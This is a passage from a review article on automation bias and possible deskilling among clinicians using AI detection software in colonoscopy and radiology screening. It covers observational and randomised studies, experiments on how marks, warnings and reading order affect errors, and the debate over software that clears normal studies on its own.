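There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the drop in detection. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the busier schedule may have left the doctors hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no record of how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when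 endoscopists do most of their looking.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. If these people had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the endoscopists were as skilled as before. The researchers could only partly adjust for this because they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

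The results on AI-on days also fit this explanation. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a higher rate than on AI-off days but lower than before they had any software. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. The same increase from the original 28.4% would have given about 34%. A lower rate of adenomas among the patients would explain why both later figures were lower than expected, but so would tired or careless endoscopists.

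Other figures suggest that the patients' risk had not fallen. Patients with a lower risk should also have had fewer cancers and fewer advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. Instead, the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after, and the average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06. We would expect this if the endoscopists had started to overlook smaller growths but still caught the serious ones. However, the counts are too small to reveal a moderate change in the patients' risk.

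The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain this pattern, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four centres.

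Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience were unlikely to change much over three months for unrelated reasons. That experience also makes a true loss of skill unlikely in so short a time. Osmani thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the original paper, call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist used to software finding the polyps may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing every fold of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They do not think this is harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails.

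In their reply to the letters, three of the Polish paper's co-authors call their work hypothesis-generating and say that better studies must establish whether the effect is real, which seems a fair assessment.

### After the software was gone

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any loss of skill persisted after endoscopists stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists, who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

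| | Before AI | AI on | AI off, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the last column, the Polish figures come from days without AI that fell between days with it, while the Norwegian figures come from after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance may dip while the software is in regular use and recover once it is removed. If so, the Polish result would reflect a temporary dependence on prompts rather than a lasting loss of skill.

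The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline confined to those.

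Neither study tested anything like filtering. The endoscopists examined the whole bowel every time and saw as much healthy tissue as before, so a shortage of normal examples did not cause the drop in the Polish detection rate. The closest equivalent in radiology is a reader who has worked with marked mammograms for months and then has to read without the marks for a day.

The authors' reply in the same exchange as van de Sande and colleagues mentions a closer parallel from aviation, where research has linked heavy automation to weaker manual flying. A pilot on autopilot is not practising manual flying, just as a radiologist does not practise on a study that the software has removed. But a radiologist with a filtered list still interprets images all day, and so keeps far more of the skill than a pilot who rarely flies by hand.

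### Trainees

Trainees are at greater risk because they have not yet built up a memory of what normal images look like. In a talk reported by AuntMinnieEurope, Annemiek Snoeckx, chair of radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, described the fear that trainees will not develop deep pattern recognition if software flags everything for them. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that when software moves an urgent study to the top of the list, trainees know that something is wrong before they open it and lose the chance to find the abnormality by themselves.

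The prompts and alerts in both examples change how trainees look at a study. Filtering would affect which studies they see, depending on how the department divided the work. The same review describes how Zając and colleagues observed and interviewed 18 radiologists at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya. The radiologists imagined software that would send studies with positive findings to senior colleagues and leave the apparently normal ones for juniors to check.

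That arrangement would shift the problem the breast radiologist described from juniors to their seniors. The juniors would see plenty of normal variation but little disease, and they need to learn both. They would also be checking lists with very few abnormal studies, and people in the prevalence experiments missed the most under those conditions.

Some evidence from colonoscopy suggests that clinicians can learn from AI prompts. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally. They report that the AI-trained group had better quality measures when later working independently. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or supervision could account for the result.

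The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found many more polyps with the software on. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% before the software was introduced to 36.3% after it was removed, but almost all of that gain disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between the endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also lasted long enough for beginners to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm from the software.

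### What radiologists would still see

Software that filters out normal studies still leaves many on a screening list, so whether a radiologist sees far fewer of them depends mostly on staffing. A radiologist who reads the NHS minimum of 4,000 studies a year sees about 20 cancers and 3,980 normal studies. Suppose software removes half of the normal studies and no cancers. If the service refills the list to 4,000 flagged studies, the radiologist will see about 40 cancers and 3,960 normal studies, which doubles their practice with cancer and barely reduces their practice with healthy tissue. If the service lets the list shrink, the radiologist will see about 20 cancers and 1,990 normal studies, a total well below the minimum.

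The consultant's point about range still stands, because the normal studies left on a filtered list are the ones the software flagged as suspicious. That may not matter much for reading the list day to day, since the reader has to tell cancer from healthy tissue that resembles it and can learn the difference from these studies. Easy normal studies matter more when the reader has to work without the filter. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warns in the Science Media Centre reaction that a cyberattack can suddenly cut off AI support. In a department that relied on filtering, this would return thousands of ordinary studies to radiologists who had grown unused to them. Those radiologists might also have to read ordinary studies when auditing what the software removes, or after moving to a hospital that doesn't filter.

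Easy normal studies could also give radiologists a standard for comparison. The readers in Gur and colleagues' prevalence experiment may have rated each chest image against the others they had just seen. If radiologists do this over years, reading many suspicious-looking but healthy breasts could change what they regard as ordinary. A faint mass would then stand out less, so they would miss cancers rather than recall patients needlessly.

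Snoeckx also described an optimistic possibility in which AI catches subtle disease and gives radiologists more time for abnormal studies. This is plausible if departments use the saved hours that way, but they may instead cut staff or clear a backlog.

Departments could also deliberately give radiologists normal studies to read again. A filter sets aside thousands of these a year, so a radiologist could read a batch at regular intervals. It is less clear how many would be enough, or whether radiologists would read them as carefully as they do for real patients.

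### Measuring a slow change

Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the screening trials measured how years of reading filtered lists affect a radiologist's skill. To measure this, researchers would have to assign some radiologists to filtered lists and others to complete ones, and test both groups at the start and about once a year afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in turn. That design suits a temporary effect, but a lasting loss would carry over into the next period and bias the comparison, so separate groups would be better here.

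Each test would need a new but equally difficult set of studies, read without prompts and including ordinary normal studies of the kind the filter removes. Radiologists should rate how suspicious each study looks as well as decide on recall. The ratings would show whether they had become worse at telling normal from abnormal or had only changed their threshold for recall. Researchers should also record reading times and the number of studies each person reads in the clinic, because otherwise the effect of reading fewer studies could be mistaken for the effect of reading a narrower range of them.

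If the software both filters the list and adds prompts to the studies that remain, either function could cause a decline in skill. Comparing radiologists who have only the filter with others who have only the prompts would separate the two effects.

The study need not be very large. Suppose each radiologist reads 300 normal cases in each test and calls 93% of them normal. Chance alone would then change a radiologist's measured specificity by about two percentage points between tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the groups, researchers would need about eight radiologists in each group, or about 24 if individual radiologists also drift by around three points for unrelated reasons. Detecting a change in sensitivity would probably take more radiologists, because each test can include only a limited number of cancers. It might be harder to keep the groups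 separate for several years, since radiologists change jobs and hospitals replace their software.

Trainees have no earlier reading skill to measure against, so researchers would have to compare those who learn on filtered lists with others at the same stage who learn on complete ones. For qualified radiologists, the last test should come some months after they return to complete lists. If a radiologist's results recover within weeks, he or she has probably only readjusted. A radiologist who still recalls too many healthy women after six months has lost some skill that takes time to relearn.

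## Tested and proposed ways to reduce these errors

Hospitals can try to reduce automation bias by changing what the software shows radiologists, when it shows it, and what radiologists know about its mistakes. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly on volunteers without medical training. The evidence for checklists, audits and putting some normal studies back on filtered lists is less direct.

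### A box around the suspicious area

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes the most relevant experiment with radiologists. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half showed lung cancer. In three sessions the radiologists also saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", which they believed came from an AI program. One of the researchers had chosen these results and made 12 wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The analysis leaves out one radiologist who did not fully believe the cover story.

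In one session, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "Abnormal". The other two sessions with AI had no box. In one, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on record, and in the other that they would be deleted. The table gives the error rates, estimated by a statistical model, for the 12 radiographs where the AI's result was wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | False alarms when the AI said "Abnormal" |
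|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong AI results clearly misled the radiologists. Misses and false alarms both rose, which a general change in decision threshold could not explain. The session without AI always came first, so familiarity with the images should have helped them in the later sessions.

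When the AI boxed its findings, the radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers it had called normal (p = 0.04), even though those images had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the images that had them, leaving more attention for the rest. If so, marks can help readers find what the software leaves unmarked, whereas the eye-tracking experiments raised the concern that marks narrow the search.

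This is weak evidence that the box helps. Five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every image three times, so practice could explain the improvement. The difference in false alarms between the sessions with and without a box could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). No radiograph had more than one lesion, so the experiment can't show whether a box around one finding makes radiologists miss another.

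The radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay on record than when they believed it would be deleted (p = 0.03). The difference in misses was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists hesitate to contradict a recorded result because agreeing with it seems safer if the patient later sues. Nobody could sue over the experiment, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital. But the difference in false alarms was only about two readings out of 40. Deleting the results would also prevent a hospital from finding out later which cancers the software missed. The hospital could keep them in a separate log for quality checks, although a court might still demand the log.

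### When the marks appear and what they say

Much of the other evidence comes from experiments by psychologists at the University of Warwick. Untrained volunteers looked for cancers edited into normal mammograms, as in the experiments by Kunar and colleagues described earlier.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) builds on earlier work about when the computer's marks should appear. One mammogram in ten showed cancer, and a red box marked most of the cancers but was misplaced or absent for the rest. Twenty volunteers missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were on the screen from the start, and 21% when they had to answer before the boxes appeared and again afterward. False alarms did not increase.

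Delaying the marks helped the volunteers find cancers with a misplaced box. The difference was not significant for cancers without any box (p = 0.14), which are the ones radiologists worry most about missing. With delayed marks, the volunteers missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because people are reluctant to change an answer they have committed to.

Making the boxes optional worked less well. Another 19 volunteers gave a first answer and could then choose to see the boxes, which they did for only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but had fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). In Drew and colleagues' experiment, interactive marks did not reduce detection of unmarked targets, but participants earned points for good performance and may have consulted the marks more often than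 these volunteers did.

Marks can also show how suspicious an area is. A box that appears only above a cut-off leaves out this information, so in theory a graded mark should be more useful. In a laboratory test of this idea, fifteen volunteers had to find a slightly redder patch among six patches of coloured dots, with a ring as an imperfect clue. They were more accurate when the ring's colour showed the strength of the clue than when the ring was only present or absent (p = 0.017).

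The advantage was smaller in a second group of 12 volunteers. They did better with graded rings than with yes-or-no rings set to a loose cut-off (p < 0.03), but not clearly better than with yes-or-no rings set to a strict cut-off (p = 0.10). They still missed more targets when targets were rare. A third group of 15 saw a coloured asterisk beside each patch instead of a ring, and still did better when the colour was graded only above the cut-off than with a yes-or-no signal (p = 0.036).

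Lunit's breast software already shows a score beside each mark, and low scores may have helped the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment dismiss false marks. But a cancer that falls just below the cut-off gets no mark, so the reader sees no score for it. Shading the areas below the cut-off as well might give the reader a faint hint of such a cancer, along with many more false hints in healthy tissue.

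In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a message beside the mammogram. They tested four groups of 36 to 39 people, each of whom viewed 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The simulated software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. On flagged images, two groups saw "Cancer Present" and the other two saw "Cancer Likely". On the remaining images, one group in each pair saw no message, while the other saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

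Overall, people still missed more cancers that the software had not flagged, so a mark that grabs attention can't be the only cause of automation bias. They missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when only suspicious images did (p = 0.007). The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest. False alarms did not differ significantly between groups.

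The group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, which doesn't fit the other results, and Patterson and Kunar can't explain why. They also had no group working without the software, so the experiment compares ways of showing the software's results but doesn't show whether any of them is better than reading without the software.

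One practical suggestion is for AI software to stop displaying negative results. The German PRAIM viewer tagged more than half of its studies "normal" before the radiologist opened them, and Bernstein's sham program also displayed "Normal". Removing the tag would be easy, and a trial could compare radiologists who see it with those who don't. The benefit may be limited, since a radiologist who knows how the software works can infer a negative result from the absence of a mark.

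### Warning readers about mistakes

Kunar and Watson tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance on the boxes. In each of three experiments, they told about 20 volunteers that the boxes greatly help people find cancer, and warned about 20 others of the risks. A mild warning, that the boxes were likely to cause a miss if used incorrectly, had no detectable effect.

The strong warning told volunteers that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When half of the images showed cancer, volunteers who received this warning missed fewer cancers when the box was misplaced (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms on wrongly marked normal images (p = 0.03). When one image in ten showed cancer, the warning reduced only these false alarms (p = 0.005). It did not significantly reduce misses of cancers without a box at either prevalence.

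The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the strong warning, because the other group was encouraged to use the boxes, which could explain some of the difference. It is also impractical for a hospital to buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it. Kunar and Watson suggest training that shows clinicians where the software goes wrong, which seems more useful than a general caution. For example, a radiologist who knows that a product often misses distorted breast tissue can look for it when the software marks nothing.

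### Reading first and marking more

Requiring radiologists to read the image before seeing the software's output is an old idea. Patterson and Kunar describe it as standard practice with CAD, yet Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD in American clinics. The rule may not help much if radiologists search less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss.

A stricter version would make radiologists record their decision first, then allow the software to add recalls but not remove them. The PRAIM safety net worked roughly like this, since its alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a study normal. Such a rule would have prevented the reversals in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, where radiologists withdrew 168 positive readings after seeing the AI's results. It would have kept 57 true positives but also 111 false positives.

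If one woman in 200 had cancer, instead of one in two, the same rates would mean that a rule against withdrawing recalls kept nearly 400 false positive readings for each correct one. The actual harm would probably be smaller, because radiologists raise fewer false alarms on an ordinary list and a third reader or panel clears some of them. Still, the rule gives up one of the software's main benefits. One compromise is to let the software cancel a recall only if another radiologist, who has not seen its output, agrees.

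Lowering the AI's threshold for marking findings reduces the number it misses, rather than changing how readers respond to those misses. In the example based on Milch and colleagues' figures, moving from the stricter to the looser threshold would flag about ten more cancers and about 2,770 more healthy women per 10,000 mammograms. Readers in Taib and colleagues' study spent nine seconds longer on mammograms with four or more marks than on those with none. If every extra false flag added nine seconds, reading the 10,000 mammograms would take about seven hours longer.

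Spending seven hours to mark ten more cancers seems reasonable, though radiologists would find many of them anyway. Unnecessary recalls could matter more. If the extra flags led radiologists to recall an additional 2% of those 2,770 women, about 55 healthy women would come back for tests. Graded marks might prevent some of these recalls by showing that most of the extra flags are weak.

### Checklists, returned normal studies and audits

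A checklist is meant to counter satisfaction of search by making the reader consider the rest of the image after finding something. Two experiments described earlier indirectly support this idea. Williams's radiologists rarely missed the large breast mass when a list of possible findings named it. Adding a nodule no longer reduced accuracy when Berbaum's readers described their search aloud. But a real checklist can't name every unexpected finding, and few radiologists could describe their search aloud for every study in a busy clinic.

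A checklist used with AI could cover what the software does not mark. If a product marks only nodules, consolidation and collapsed lungs, a short checklist might include the ribs, the soft tissue and the area below the diaphragm. A longer one would cover more but take more time, and readers might start ticking items without looking.

A checklist could also make radiologists report more findings without helping them see more. In recent experiments, a first finding made them more reluctant to report anything else, which reduced both detections and false alarms. A checklist that only reversed this reluctance would increase false alarms again. A test should therefore use images with one marked finding, include a second, unmarked finding in only some of them, and count both misses and false alarms.

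Returning some removed studies to the reading list is meant to keep radiologists from losing skill. In the earlier example with a cancer prevalence of 0.4%, the software removes 4,980 normal studies from 10,000. Returning a random 5% of them, unlabeled, would add about 250 studies to a list of 5,020 and lower the prevalence only from 0.80% to 0.76%. The reader would regularly see ordinary tissue and could no longer assume that the software had flagged every study. It is unclear whether 250 studies would be enough to preserve skill.

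Reading the returned studies would also test the filter, but only weakly where disease is rare. If radiologists found no cancer in 250 of them, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80. A service would need to read about 3,000 removed studies and find no cancer to show that fewer than one in 1,000 contain it. Sampling works better for chest radiographs. At the five British sites in Storey and colleagues' silent trial, a 5% sample of a year's removed studies would have contained one or two of the 31 clinically significant misses.

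Screening programmes can learn more by checking how the software rated the earlier mammogram of every woman later diagnosed with cancer. This takes years but doesn't depend on a small sample. Where radiologists still read every study, a service can also collect the cancers they found without the software's help. These cases are available sooner but leave out cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

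Showing such cases to radiologists would give them feedback they rarely get in ordinary work. The service should also tell them how many studies the software rated correctly over the same period. Otherwise, seeing only missed cancers could make the software seem much less reliable than it is and lead radiologists to ignore its correct marks. Audits should continue after every software update, because experience with the old version could mislead radiologists about the new one.

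### Dividing the work

In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose the more radical solution of no longer having radiologists and software do the same task together. Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* gives the editorial's publication date as 29 July 2025. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar says that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings, which he calls automation neglect. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the editorial's argument that separate responsibilities avoid both problems.

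RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. In the first, the software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. The third and most controversial divides the cases themselves, with some handled by AI alone, some by radiologists alone, and the rest by both. A screening system could then clear normal studies and pass only the abnormal ones to radiologists.

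The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had opposed this kind of autonomy five years earlier, in a letter to the FDA after its workshop on AI in imaging (ACR and RSNA, 2020). HealthITAnalytics' *ACR, RSNA Caution FDA Against Autonomous AI in Medical Imaging* quotes them as calling it "premature" to consider approving such algorithms, and Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that they explicitly included software that identifies normal examinations.

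They argued that algorithms often perform poorly on different patient populations, that hospitals use different machines and imaging protocols, and that nobody had a reliable way to ensure that an algorithm kept working over time. The software would also have to match the physician it replaced in using the patient's context and noticing secondary findings. They wanted wider supervised use first, but they supported autonomous software that looks for undiagnosed chronic diseases, such as osteoporosis, in scans taken for other reasons and alerts the patient's doctors.

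Some of these objections are weaker now. Storey and colleagues tested a filter for a year at five hospital sites. Their study covers one product in one country, but it is better evidence about varied machines and patients than regulators had in 2020. The Danish comparison still supports the objection about context, because software set to match the radiologists' sensitivity missed more critical findings than their reports did. No single trial can show that software will keep working after a hospital changes its machines.

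In more recent comments to the FDA, RSNA opposes a proposal to exempt detection and triage software from premarket notification, a review that manufacturers must complete before selling a device. ACR (2026) also commented on that proposal, and ACR (2025) responded to an FDA request about measuring how AI devices perform in real use. RSNA's opposition suggests that it still wants close oversight, but doesn't show whether it thinks software should ever clear studies alone.

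The disagreement is partly about timing. Rajpurkar and Topol also want clinical evidence from pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes and publish their results. They suggest that independent bodies certify the software. A pilot can keep a human check, as the Córdoba trial did by having other radiologists read every study. Afterwards, the service faces the hard decision of whether the results justify ending that second reading.

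If radiologists did not read the studies that software cleared as normal, automation bias could not affect those studies, but radiologists also could not catch the software's mistakes in them. Automation bias could still affect the remaining studies, because radiologists would know that the software had flagged them as suspicious. If the software also marked the images, radiologists could still overlook abnormalities it left unmarked.

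Having radiologists read each image before they see the software's output would keep a human reading of every study, but would save less time than letting software clear studies alone. How much protection that would remove depends on how many people read each study now. In a programme with double reading, software could replace only the second reader, so one person would still see every mammogram. American screening mostly relies on a single reader, so a mammogram cleared by software would have no human reader.
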